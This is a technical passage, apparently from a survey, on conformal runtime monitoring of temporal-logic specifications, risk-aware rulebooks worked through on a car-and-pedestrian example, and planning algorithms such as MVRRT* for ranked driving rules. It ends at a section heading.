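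Ranking the largest error from each run avoids the union bound. For each of the 99 calibration runs, the engineer finds the largest of the ten rules' errors, then sorts the 99 maximums. If the 90th smallest is 1.0, then with probability at least 90% none of the ten errors in a new run exceeds 1.0. If the errors have different units, the engineer must first scale them. The choice of scale determines which rules get wide margins, but the guarantee holds for any scale fixed beforehand.

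*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to monitors whose only input is images. Its formulas concern the recent past, such as "the car has kept its distance for the last 16 steps". There are 70 basic formulas, each combining one of seven conditions visible in the images, such as clearance in a given direction, with one of five time windows and either "always" or "eventually". A neural network estimates the robustness of all 70, and users can combine the formulas with "and" and "or" without retraining it. The robustness of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' robustness, and that of an "or" is the maximum. Neither falls when its inputs rise, so lower bounds on the basic formulas give a lower bound on any formula built from them, and a single calibration covers every combination.

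The researchers compared this design with a network that estimates only the seven current values and stores them to build a history, and with a baseline that uses the union bound. The data included 1,066 calibration and 567 test scenarios from Waymo's public driving dataset, each 8.8 seconds long. The table shows results for one requirement, that front clearance be sufficient throughout the last 16 steps, with a target of 90%.

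| Monitor | Amount subtracted from the estimate | Time steps certified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 5.49 | 46.4% |
| Estimates current values | 2.94 | 74.4% |
| Estimates the basic formulas | 1.91 | 85.5% |

The requirement was met at nearly every time step, so a perfect monitor would have certified nearly 100%. The union bound made the monitor more than twice as cautious as necessary. Estimating current values is easier for the network, but the margin must then cover the worst error among 17 estimates. In a simulated crossroad with three pedestrians, that design had the smaller margin for windows of up to about three steps, but at 16 steps the other design's margin was a quarter as large.

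The results are limited evidence about real perception for two reasons. The researchers drew the Waymo images as small overhead views of the recorded traffic, so the network never had to detect a pedestrian in a camera image. They also recalculated the margin for each formula from stored errors, and a single margin that covers all formulas at once would be at least as large.

### What the guarantee averages over

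The 90% is an average over everything random in collecting the data and running the system, including the calibration data. Another engineer who collected 99 other trajectories would get a different $C$, and her monitor might be right more or less often. For 99 continuously distributed errors and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the actual success rate across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 errors, it is about 0.3 points.

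The guarantee also averages over situations. Suppose 95% of driving is on quiet roads, where the bound always holds, and 5% is near schools, where it never holds. The overall rate is 95%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee, but the monitor is useless near schools. Engineers can calibrate separately for school zones, but only with enough data from them.

The guarantee also does not mean that at least 90% of the monitor's "safe" verdicts are correct. If the monitor issues "safe" verdicts in only 20% of runs, half of them could be wrong without violating the guarantee, because the errors would occur in just 10% of all runs.

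In Hoxha and colleagues' Waymo results, one safety-critical requirement was met at 96% of time steps. The monitor that estimates the basic formulas certified 85% of time steps as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. But it also certified 31.9% of the time steps at which the requirement was violated. The bound still held more than 90% of the time, as guaranteed, because violations were rare. The monitor that estimates current values certified only 10.4% of the time steps with violations, but it also certified fewer time steps overall (71.9%).

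These figures come from a guarantee that covers one randomly chosen moment in each scenario. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated their monitors for a stronger guarantee, a 90% probability that the bound holds at every moment of a scenario. Neither monitor then certified any violation, but the share of time steps they certified for this requirement fell to 52% and 46%. The stronger guarantee is more relevant to a collision-related rule because an error at a single moment can be enough to cause a crash.

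### When deployment differs from calibration

The argument about ranks fails under distribution shift, when the new trajectory comes from a different source than the calibration data. A monitor calibrated in dry weather may have far larger errors in heavy rain, and its bound could then hold in only 60% of runs while it still reports 90%. Hoxha and colleagues' test does not cover this case because they drew their calibration and test scenarios at random from the same part of the dataset.

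One remedy is to assume a limit on the shift, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for an unrelated application, that a shift of at most $\epsilon$ lowers the guaranteed probability by at most $\epsilon$. A 90% guarantee therefore becomes 85% if $\epsilon = 0.05$.

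To keep 90% coverage, the engineer can calibrate for 95% and use the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 1.1 metres instead of 0.8, a predicted robustness of 1.2 guarantees a robustness of only 0.1. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method gives no finite bound once the shift $\epsilon$ reaches the permitted failure probability. A monitor with a 99% target can therefore tolerate only a shift smaller than 0.01.

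Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on an F-16's simulated altitude, with a target of 80%. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration data and 3.5 feet to the test data, and estimated the resulting shift as 0.142. The corrected monitor therefore used roughly the 94th percentile of the errors. In 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration trajectories each, it reached the target, while the uncorrected version fell short. Two other monitors reached 80% even without the correction because their margins were already wider than necessary.

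The weak point is $\epsilon$, which Zhao and colleagues estimated by comparing calibration errors with errors from the test conditions. An engineer does not have those test errors before deployment. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating $\epsilon$ as a setting that makes the monitor more robust, but the guarantee then depends on a guess about how much deployment conditions will differ from calibration conditions.

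If some deployment data are available, the engineer can reweight the calibration errors instead. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for STL formulas learned from examples. It estimates how much more or less likely each trajectory is in deployment than in the original data, and weights that trajectory's error accordingly. Suppose it rains in 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the deployment data. Each rainy error then counts five times and each dry one about 0.56 times. Reweighting corrects for a different mix of familiar situations, so it can't account for rain if the calibration data contain none.

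### When the system's actions change the data

A monitor can cause a distribution shift if the system acts on its verdicts. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), the controller calculates the lowest robustness over all trajectories within the conformal bounds, and a negative value triggers a safety override. Suppose an engineer calibrated such a monitor on a car without the override. Once the override is enabled, the car brakes earlier and more often, its cameras record different scenes, and other road users respond differently. The errors measured during calibration may then no longer represent those that occur with the override enabled.

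A planner that maximizes predicted robustness tends to select trajectories whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose it compares 20 equally safe trajectories, and each prediction independently has a 10% chance of overestimating robustness by more than 0.8. The planner will choose the trajectory with the largest overestimate, which exceeds 0.8 with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A bound that holds for 90% of individual trajectories would then fail for about 88% of the chosen ones. Real candidates differ in safety and their errors are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is still optimistic.

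The engineer can avoid this by running the complete system, including its planner and override, and calibrating on the trajectories it chooses. But if the new margin makes the car more cautious, its choices change again and the calibration is out of date. She can repeat the process until the margin settles, though it may not, and then collect fresh data for a final calibration.

Zhao and colleagues' drone experiment involves a simpler change in a system's own behaviour. They calibrated monitors on a simulated swarm with a reference speed of 6 and tested them on one with a reference speed of 5.9. That shift is small and fixed during the test, so a single value of $\epsilon$ can cover it. But when the car's behaviour depends on the monitor, the shift depends on the margin the engineer is trying to calculate.

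## Combining priority, violation and risk in one specification

In March 2026 Wongpiromsarn combined rulebooks with risk measures in a format called risk-aware rulebooks. Each rule keeps its place in the ranking and gets its own risk measure. The format also allows other road users to respond differently to each trajectory the car could choose.

### From rules to risk-aware rules

The construction has four steps:

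1. List the **scenarios**. A scenario $\omega$ covers what the car cannot know in advance, such as how attentive the nearby pedestrians are, and each scenario has a probability.
2. Give the **response** in each scenario. A function $E(\tau, \omega)$ returns what the environment does in scenario $\omega$ if the car follows trajectory $\tau$. The same pedestrian may wait if the car keeps its speed and cross if it slows down.
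3. Apply each rule $r$ to the car's trajectory together with the response. The violation score $r(\tau, E(\tau,\omega))$ now varies with the scenario, so it is a random variable, written $r_\tau$.
4. Apply the rule's own risk measure $\rho_r$ and subtract the rule's threshold $\gamma_r$:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max(\rho_r(r_\tau) - \gamma_r,\; 0)$$

The result is the trajectory's excess risk on that rule. The rules keep their ranking, and the planner compares trajectories by excess risk the same way it would compare them by known violation scores.

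The threshold works like the clipping described earlier, but applies to a risk instead of a score. Trajectories whose risk is within the threshold tie on that rule and are compared on the next rule.

The comparison is again a preorder. Each trajectory has one non-negative number per rule, and the finitely many rules are already ranked, so the result is an ordinary rulebook over the car's own trajectories. The proof by Censi and colleagues that rulebooks have no cycles applies unchanged, whichever risk measures the specification uses.

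As with clipping, every trajectory gets its numbers before any comparison. A planner that instead preferred whichever trajectory does better in most scenarios could go round in circles. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely and three trajectories have these violation scores on a single rule:

| Scenario | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Trajectory A beats B in two of the three scenarios, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The three trajectories tie under any of the four risk measures described earlier, because each scores 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability.

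### A pedestrian who may step out

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road. A group of pedestrians is walking along the sidewalk next to its lane, 25 metres ahead. The car has four candidate trajectories:

- **Keep speed**, staying in the centre of the lane.
- **Slow gently**, at a comfortable 1 m/s².
- **Brake hard**, at 4.5 m/s², and stop.
- **Shift sideways**, leaving the lane by 1 metre at an unchanged 15 m/s, which clears anyone who steps out.

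Four scenarios cover the pedestrians' behaviour. In the table, "yes" means that someone enters the road.

| Scenario | Probability | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Shift sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0.98 | No | No | No | No |
| Someone enters whatever the car does | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone crosses if the car slows at all | 0.009 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
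| Someone crosses if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.01 | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Total probability of someone entering** | | **0.001** | **0.01** | **0.02** | **0.001** |

The scenario in which someone enters the road regardless of what the car does represents a child running out or an adult tripping. In the two scenarios below it, people who want to cross mistake the car's braking for an invitation to cross.

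The specification has four rules. The collision rule scores the squared speed at which the car hits a pedestrian, and the lane rule scores the distance outside the lane. The traffic-flow rule scores how far the car's lowest speed falls below the speed limit, and the comfort rule scores the square of the amount by which braking exceeds a comfortable level. The collision rule ranks above the lane rule, which ranks above both the traffic-flow and comfort rules. Those two are not ranked against each other.

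| Trajectory | Collision, if someone enters | Lane | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Shift sideways | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently over 25 metres reduces the car's speed to $\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 25} \approx 13.2$ m/s. Braking hard stops the car in $15^2/(2 \cdot 4.5) = 25$ metres, just as it reaches the pedestrians.

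Slowing gently raises the expected collision score because it makes an impact ten times as likely but only 22% less severe by this measure. The expected score is $0.001 \cdot 225 = 0.225$ if the car keeps its speed and $0.01 \cdot 175 = 1.75$, nearly eight times as high, if it slows gently. Slowing gently would reduce the expected score only if it multiplied the probability of someone entering by less than $225/175$, or about 1.29.

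### Which trajectory wins

The scores for lane keeping, traffic flow and comfort are the same in every scenario, so all four risk measures return them unchanged. For collisions, the risk measure matters a great deal:

| Collision risk | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard or shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 | 0 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 0.999 | 0 | 175 | 0 |
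| CVaR at 0.99 | 22.5 | 175 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.999 | 225 | 175 | 0 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 | 0 |

The winner also depends on the thresholds. Suppose first that the lane threshold is below 1 metre, so that shifting sideways counts as a violation, and that the thresholds for traffic flow and comfort are zero. The results are then:

| Risk measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Winner |
|---|---|---|
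| Expected value | 0.225 or more | Keep speed |
| Expected value | Below 0.225 | Brake hard |
| VaR at 0.999 or lower | Any, including 0 | Keep speed |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 22.5 or more | Keep speed |
| CVaR at 0.99 | Below 22.5 | Brake hard |
| CVaR at 0.999, VaR above 0.999, or worst case | 225 or more | Keep speed |
| CVaR at 0.999, VaR above 0.999, or worst case | From 175 to just below 225 | Slow gently |
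| CVaR at 0.999, VaR above 0.999, or worst case | Below 175 | Brake hard |

If the lane threshold is 1 metre or more, shifting sideways has no excess risk on any rule. It then beats braking hard or slowing gently wherever the table lists either as the winner, and ties with keeping speed wherever the table lists that as the winner.

The VaR row with a threshold of zero is an ordinary chance constraint, because VaR at 0.999 is zero exactly when the collision probability is at most 0.001. Keeping speed just meets that limit.

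Slowing gently is optimal only if the collision threshold is at least 175 but below the risk of keeping speed, and the lane threshold is below 1 metre. Braking hard is optimal if the collision threshold is below 175, and keeping speed is optimal if the threshold is at or above the risk of keeping speed. With CVaR, keeping speed is riskier than slowing gently only at levels above $174.775/175$, or about 0.9987. Wongpiromsarn gives that level as a case in which slowing gently is optimal but does not repeat the thresholds. With a collision threshold of zero, slowing gently would rank below braking hard at every level.

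These conditions are also hard to defend. Under the worst-case measure, a threshold of 175 permits hitting a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s (about 48 km/h). A regulator that wanted cars to slow near pedestrians would do better to write a rule about speed near sidewalks than to look for a collision threshold that happens to have that effect.

### Setting the thresholds

Thresholds are easy to set too loosely, because what they permit is often unclear until someone works through a case. In a September 2026 paper, Wongpiromsarn specifies a highway merge, in which a car moves into a gap between two others:

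| Rule, highest first | Violation score | Risk measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Depth of overlap between vehicles | CVaR at 0.95 | 0.015 m |
| Do not force the car behind to brake | Its hardest braking | CVaR at 0.9 | 2.75 m/s² |
| Keep a three-second gap, front and rear | Missing seconds | CVaR at 0.9 | 2.0 s |
| Ride comfort | Excess acceleration and curvature | None needed | 0 |

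This "three-second rule" is satisfied if the gap averages one second in the worst tenth of cases, because it allows an average shortfall of two seconds. The car would also pass the collision rule if it crashed with an overlap of 15 centimetres in one of the 200 simulation runs used to estimate CVaR and had no collision in the other 199. The worst 5% consists of ten runs, so the CVaR would be $0.15/10 = 0.015$ metres.

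Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write an ordinary rulebook for judging behaviour after the event, and that designers could then add a risk measure to each rule for planning. But adding a threshold is not one of the refinements that preserve a rulebook's existing preferences. If a pedestrian is certain to step out, for example, the ordinary rulebook strictly prefers braking hard to keeping speed, while the risk-aware version with a collision threshold of 225 prefers keeping speed. A regulator that publishes only the rules and their ranking therefore leaves the most important choice, the threshold, to the manufacturer.

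### Safe trajectories and justified trade-offs

Wongpiromsarn calls a trajectory *safe* if its excess risk is zero on every rule, and *optimal* if no other trajectory is strictly better. Every safe trajectory is optimal, because excess risk cannot be negative. If a safe trajectory exists, every optimal trajectory is also safe, because a safe trajectory is better than an unsafe one on at least one rule and worse on none. A planner that finds a safe trajectory can therefore stop searching.

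This meaning of "safe" differs from the everyday one. In the example, a car that brakes hard never hits anyone, but with zero thresholds for traffic flow and comfort it is not safe, because it delays traffic and jolts its passengers. A car that keeps its speed is safe under VaR at 0.999, even though it hits a pedestrian at 15 m/s once in a thousand such encounters.

All safe trajectories also tie, so the planner can miss an easy improvement. With VaR at 0.999 and a lane threshold of 1 metre, keeping speed and shifting sideways are both safe, and the planner may choose either. Yet shifting removes the collision risk entirely, and its lane deviation is within the threshold the author set. An author can break the tie by adding the expected collision score as a new rule at the bottom, with a threshold of zero. Because this is a permitted refinement, it reverses no earlier preference.

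When no trajectory is safe, an optimal trajectory still has a trade-off property. Suppose $\tau^*$ is optimal and another trajectory $\tau'$ has a lower excess risk on some rule $r'$. Then some rule $r^*$, not ranked below $r'$, exists that $\tau'$ violates more than $\tau^*$ in scenarios with a positive total probability. The proof is short:

1. If $\tau'$ were at least as good as $\tau^*$ on every rule not ranked below $r'$, it could be worse only on rules below $r'$. Its advantage on $r'$ would outweigh those, so $\tau'$ would be strictly better, and $\tau^*$ would not be optimal.
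2. So there is a rule $r^*$, not ranked below $r'$, on which $\tau^*$ has the lower excess risk and therefore the lower risk.
3. If $\tau'$ never violated $r^*$ more than $\tau^*$ did, a monotone risk measure could not give $\tau'$ the higher risk. So $\tau'$ must violate $r^*$ more in some scenarios, and these cannot all have probability zero.

An investigator can use this to question the car's choice. Suppose the thresholds make slowing gently the best option, and someone asks why the car held up traffic when it could have kept its speed. The car slowed because keeping its speed does worse on the collision rule if a pedestrian trips into the road, since it would hit her at 15 m/s instead of 13.2 m/s.

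That answer satisfies the theorem but is a weak justification. The scenario has a probability of 0.001, and in another scenario, nine times as likely, slowing gently causes a collision that keeping speed avoids. The property guarantees some compensating advantage, but not its size. The compensating rule may also be unranked against $r'$, so a delay could be explained simply by a smoother ride for the passengers.

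Wongpiromsarn also proves a version for single scenarios, which suits questions asked after an accident. If another trajectory would have done better on some rule in the scenario that occurred, there are three possible explanations. The scenarios in which it does better have a total probability of zero, the chosen trajectory was within its threshold on that rule, or the other trajectory had a positive probability of a higher violation on a rule not ranked lower. This version requires strictly monotone risk measures, meaning the risk must fall whenever a score falls in some scenarios of positive probability and rises in none. Of the four common measures, only the expected value generally qualifies. Making a harmless scenario even more harmless does not change the worst case, or VaR and CVaR at the high levels that safety rules use.

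### The same numbers in other approaches

The simplest alternative joins all four rules into one formula and requires it to hold with a stated probability. Keeping speed satisfies this formula with probability 0.999. The other three trajectories satisfy it with probability 0 because each always breaks a lower-priority rule. Slowing gently and braking hard delay traffic, and shifting sideways leaves the lane. A required probability of up to 0.999 therefore selects keeping speed. No trajectory meets a stricter requirement, although two of the four never hit anyone.

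A sensible design puts only the collision rule in the chance constraint and minimises the sum of the other scores. If the permitted collision probability is below 0.001, only braking hard and shifting sideways remain. Their other scores total 27.25 and 1 respectively, so the car shifts sideways. Wongpiromsarn describes this design as a risk-aware rulebook with two levels. The design works well here, but like any hard constraint, the chance constraint leaves no solution if every available trajectory breaks it, for example when an oncoming truck rules out shifting sideways and ice rules out braking hard. The rulebook still ranks the two remaining trajectories. With a collision threshold of zero, keeping speed ranks first by expected value and slowing gently ranks first by worst case.

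A weighted sum of expected scores always returns an answer. With every weight set to 1, the totals are 0.225 for keeping speed, 3.52 for slowing gently, 27.25 for braking hard and 1 for shifting sideways, so the car keeps its speed. If the collision weight changes to $w$, keeping speed has a total of $0.225w$, and the car shifts sideways once $w$ exceeds $1/0.225$, or about 4.44. With the remaining weights still at 1, the car brakes hard only if the lane weight exceeds 27.25 and the collision weight exceeds about 121. The car never slows gently under any positive weights, because keeping speed has a lower expected score on two rules and an equal one on the others.

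Those limits depend on the scene. If the probability that someone steps out regardless were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the collision weight needed for shifting sideways would rise from 4.44 to 44.4. A rulebook's choice can also change with the probability, but it changes when the risk crosses a limit the author stated for that rule alone.

Applying a risk measure to one combined robustness number again makes the result depend on the choice of units. Suppose each rule's violation score is the negative of its robustness, so the largest score determines the joint result. The worst-case values are 225 for keeping speed, 175 for slowing gently, 15 for braking hard and 1 for shifting sideways, so shifting sideways is chosen because it has the lowest value. If the engineer records the lane departure in centimetres instead of metres, shifting sideways scores 100 and braking hard is chosen.

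A more recent method, *RiSE-Drive* (2026), evaluates each candidate trajectory under several predicted futures and ranks the candidates by one score. The score combines the average outcome, the CVaR of the bad tail, and a penalty for the standard deviation across futures. It accounts for rare failures but does not give different rules separate priorities. Like variance, the standard deviation is not monotone, so a large enough weight on it can rank a candidate below another that does no better in any future.

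*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) avoids choosing a risk measure. It accepts partly ordered preferences and compares plans by stochastic dominance. When the outcomes form a single ranking, one plan dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of quality and more likely to reach at least one. The original rulebook ranks the example's six possible outcomes, from best to worst:

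1. The car keeps its speed and hits nobody.
2. It slows gently and hits nobody.
3. It brakes hard.
4. It shifts sideways.
5. It slows gently and hits someone.
6. It keeps its speed and hits someone.

Braking hard always gives the third outcome and shifting sideways always gives the fourth, so braking hard dominates. No other pair is comparable. Keeping speed, for example, is more likely than braking hard to give one of the two best outcomes, but also more likely to give the worst. Three of the four trajectories therefore remain.

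| Approach | Trajectory selected |
|---|---|
| Joint formula, probability up to 0.999 | Keep speed |
| Joint formula, probability above 0.999 | None |
| Collision probability below 0.001, then lowest sum | Shift sideways |
| Expected sum, equal weights | Keep speed |
| Expected sum, collision weight above 4.44 | Shift sideways |
| Worst case of combined robustness, in metres | Shift sideways |
| Worst case of combined robustness, in centimetres | Brake hard |
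| Stochastic dominance | Any except shift sideways |
| Risk-aware rulebook | Any, depending on the thresholds |

As the last row shows, risk-aware rulebooks can express every answer in the table, and the person writing the specification can trace each one to a stated limit on a particular rule. This flexibility is both a strength and a weakness, because the formalism itself doesn't favour any of the four trajectories. Wongpiromsarn accepts this and concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of risk measure and acceptable risk.

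### Where the response probabilities come from

These results all depend on how likely someone is to step out in response to each trajectory. Research on pedestrians supports the direction of the effect. According to *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), pedestrians tend to read a lower speed as a sign of yielding, especially when the vehicle is close. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that people start to cross earlier when a car brakes earlier and stops farther away.

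The size of the effect is much less certain. In a virtual-reality experiment by Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, a car slowed at 1.52 m/s² for a red light beyond the pedestrian. When the car gave no signal, participants crossed in front of it in 57% of trials. That is far above the 1% in the example, but the experimenters had asked participants to cross if they felt comfortable. Most of these crossings also began as soon as the gap opened, when the car was about 40 metres away. The experiment had no car that kept a constant speed, so we cannot tell from it how many crossings the braking caused.

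Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, give a formula for this kind of response. It concerns a pedestrian who wants to cross and repeatedly decides whether to go. Her probability of accepting the car's behaviour at one moment is

$$\Psi(\dot\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.7(\dot\tau - 0.5)}},$$

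where $\dot\tau$ is the rate at which the time gap (the car's distance divided by its speed) is changing. The full model mixes this with the probability of accepting the time gap itself.

At the start of the example, $\dot\tau$ is −1 if the car keeps its speed, −0.89 if it slows gently and −0.5 if it brakes hard. The formula gives probabilities of 0.072, 0.086 and 0.154 respectively. A willing pedestrian is about 1.2 times as likely to go when the car slows gently as when it keeps its speed, whereas the example used a factor of ten. Since 1.2 is below the break-even value of 1.29, slowing gently would slightly *reduce* the expected collision score if that ratio held throughout.

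The comparison is rough because the example's pedestrians are mostly walking along the road and don't want to cross, and because Amann and colleagues approximated their parameters from earlier studies. But two plausible models lead to opposite conclusions about whether slowing down helps, so the response model matters as much as the ranking of the rules.

Many prediction systems do not model such responses. *INTERACT* (2026) notes that most existing models forecast what others will do from their past movements alone, ignoring the car's planned movements. Such a predictor might give a probability of 0.001 that someone steps out, whichever trajectory the car takes. Slowing gently would then have an expected collision score of 0.175, below the 0.225 for keeping speed, and the rulebook would miss the danger it was designed to detect. *INTERACT* adapts an existing predictor, without retraining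 it, to take the car's plan into account.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that predictors that take the car's plan into account treat the car as the leader and everyone else as followers. The planner may then drive too aggressively because it relies on others getting out of the way.

More driving data will not fully solve the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, point out that recordings contain responses only to what a vehicle actually did. If human drivers slow down mainly when they see someone about to cross, the data will show many crossings in front of slowing cars, even if slowing caused none of them. Working out whether slowing leads people to cross requires experiments, simulation or explicit assumptions about cause and effect.

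### What the example leaves out

The example's probabilities and trajectories are illustrative, and small changes to them can reverse its results. Braking hard has a collision score of zero only because the car stops exactly at the pedestrians. If the car starts braking a tenth of a second later, it has 23.5 metres left and reaches them with a squared speed of 13.5. Braking hard also raises the probability that someone steps out to 0.02, twenty times the probability when keeping speed. Its expected collision score therefore becomes $0.02 \cdot 13.5 = 0.27$, higher than for keeping speed.

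Shifting sideways looks harmless because none of the four scenarios contains oncoming traffic and none of the four rules concerns other vehicles, even though the Romanian crash that inspired the example involved an oncoming car. A risk-aware rulebook can include such scenarios and rules, but it has no check for whether its author has left them out.

The car also follows its chosen trajectory to the end, so if it keeps its speed, it does not brake even after someone steps out. A real planner would react, which would lower the risk of keeping speed. And the example has no pair of trajectories where one is better on traffic flow and the other on comfort, so it does not show what happens when two rules are unranked.

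Risks that are each acceptable under a per-encounter threshold can also add up to a large risk, as with the runway monitor's missed incursions. Ma and colleagues point out more generally that locally acceptable decisions can together lead to an unsafe outcome, as when a slightly assertive merge sets off a chain of braking further back.

Comparing four trajectories takes only a few sums, and Wongpiromsarn expects the method to be most useful for this kind of comparison, where several planners generate candidates and the rulebook is used to choose among them. Searching all possible trajectories is harder. The existing algorithms for rulebooks work only with expected values and with additive rules, where the score of a whole trajectory equals the sum of the scores of its parts. The example's traffic-flow rule is not additive, because it depends on the lowest speed. If a car's lowest speed is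 2 m/s under the limit in each half of a trip, its score for the whole trip is 2, not 4. The restriction to expected values also excludes every setting in which slowing gently wins.

The algorithm in Wongpiromsarn's September 2026 paper removes both restrictions and accepts CVaR or any other risk measure, but the engineer must know a limit on how fast each risk can change as the car's plan changes, and must supply exact risk values. A simulation provides only estimates. If the pedestrian example were simulated 200 times with the car keeping its speed, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing no collisions in any run, and the estimated collision risk would then be zero.

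## Planning under ranked requirements

A ranking determines which of two trajectories is better, but a planner still has to find good trajectories to compare. If a car could choose only among five accelerations every 0.2 seconds, there would be $5^{15}$ possible three-second plans, about 30 billion, even before considering steering. Most search software avoids checking them all by minimising a single number. Debreu's result implies that a strict ranking of continuous scores generally cannot be represented by a single number, so planners for ranked rules need other methods.

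### Charging for time in violation

Minimum-violation planning makes reaching the goal mandatory and looks for the trajectory that breaks the other rules least. Reyes Castro and colleagues write the rules in a form of linear temporal logic and convert each into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state according to what is true at each step of a trajectory. The rule "never drive on the sidewalk" needs only one state, while "after a school sign, drive slowly until the end of the zone" needs two, one for inside the zone and one for outside.

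An ordinary automaton rejects a trajectory at the first step for which it has no permitted move. Reyes Castro and colleagues add the missing moves and give each a penalty equal to the rule's weight multiplied by the step's duration, so three seconds on the sidewalk at a weight of 1 adds a penalty of 3. A trajectory's total penalty for a rule is the smallest weighted time you would have to remove for the rest of the trajectory to comply.

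The planner then builds a graph. Each node records the car's position and heading and the current state of every automaton. Each edge is a short drive with one cost for each priority level. The planner adds up the costs along a path separately for each level and compares the totals lexicographically, so (0, 0, 28) beats (0, 1, 2).

Standard shortest-path methods still work on such a graph. If one route to a junction is better than another, it stays better when both continue along the same road, because the road adds the same weights to both. So the planner can discard the worse route at the junction.

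This shortcut fails for scores based on the worst moment. Suppose avoiding speeding ranks above minimizing distance, and two routes meet at a junction. The car has to exceed the speed limit by 5 m/s on the 5 km after the junction, whichever route it took to get there.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the junction | 2 m/s, 10 km | 1 m/s, 20 km |
| Whole trip, worst excess | 5 m/s, 15 km | 5 m/s, 25 km |
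| Whole trip, excess of the two parts added | 7 m/s, 15 km | 6 m/s, 25 km |

At the junction, the planner discards route A because of its higher excess. This is correct if scores are added along the route. If each route is scored by its worst moment, the two end up tied on speeding and A is better because it is shorter, but the planner has already discarded it. Halder and colleagues consider graph search unsuitable for STL robustness because graph search needs scores that can be split along the path.

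### MVRRT*

The 2013 algorithm, MVRRT* (minimum-violation RRT*), builds its graph while it searches. It extends RRT*, a planning method that grows a tree of possible paths from random samples. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a random position and heading.
2. Try to reach it from nearby nodes by the quickest path the car can drive, and reject any path that hits an obstacle.
3. Keep the connection with the lexicographically lowest violation, and break ties by travel time.
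4. Check whether any nearby node would do better if the path to it ran through the new one, and reconnect it if so.

Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best trajectory with probability 1 as the number of samples grows. The theorem does not bound the error after a given time, so a car that must act now gets the best trajectory found so far. In one simulation, an early trajectory crossed a solid centre line twice and scored (0, 2, 48.1). With more computing time, the planner found a trajectory that crossed it once and scored (0, 1, 25.17).

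The simulated car moved at constant speed among stationary obstacles. Its top-ranked rule was to stay off the sidewalk, and its second was not to cross a solid line. The third level covered two violations, adding 1 to the score for each unit of time spent driving in the wrong direction and 10 for each dotted line crossed. In one scenario, two obstacles blocked the car's lane. Without the dotted-line rule, the car returned to its lane between them. Under the full set of rules, that trajectory would have scored 87.4 on the third level, so the planner chose one that scored 84.1, in which the car stayed in the oncoming lane until it had passed both obstacles. The weight of 10 made the car spend longer in the oncoming lane, which shows that weights still matter within a single priority level.

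In another simulation, travel time ranked below all the rules. After 60 seconds of computing, the planner had a trajectory that scored (0, 0, 28.3). After 120 seconds, it had one that scored (0, 0, 1.6) but took 215.8 units of time. In a run without any rules, the car had reached its goal in 88.3 units. Under this strict ranking, the planner will accept a detour of any length to shorten its time in the wrong lane, even when the oncoming lane is empty and few passengers would want the detour.

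Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran MVRRT* on a driverless golf cart at the National University of Singapore, at about 10 km/h. The cart overtook a stalled car and returned to its own lane, although cutting through the oncoming lane would have been shorter on the curved road.

### One level at a time

Preemptive optimisation handles the ranking as a series of ordinary optimisation problems. The planner first minimises the violation of the top rule. It then minimises the violation of the second rule while keeping the first rule's violation at the minimum just found, and continues down the list in the same way.

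Suppose again that a car needs 0.6 metres more room to pass a parked van and can get it by moving $s$ metres over the lane line. If clearance ranks first, any $s$ of at least 0.6 gives zero violation at the first level, so the solver might return 2 metres. The second level minimises the lane violation while keeping the clearance violation at zero, so the solver reduces $s$ to 0.6. If comfort ranks third, the solver can still choose how smoothly the car makes that movement.

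The method is exact if the solver finds the optimum at every level. However, realistic driving problems have several separate regions of good trajectories, and most solvers improve a trajectory through small changes, so they find only the best one nearby. Suppose the top rule forbids collisions and the next one rewards progress. Stopping behind a van and driving around it both satisfy the first rule, and the solver may return the stop. At the second level, small changes can move the stopping point closer to the van, but the collision constraint prevents the car from going any further. The car therefore stays behind the van, even though driving around it would make more progress. Penlington and colleagues call this myopia, because the planner commits to a trajectory at one level without accounting for the levels below.

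### Relaxing rules in order of priority

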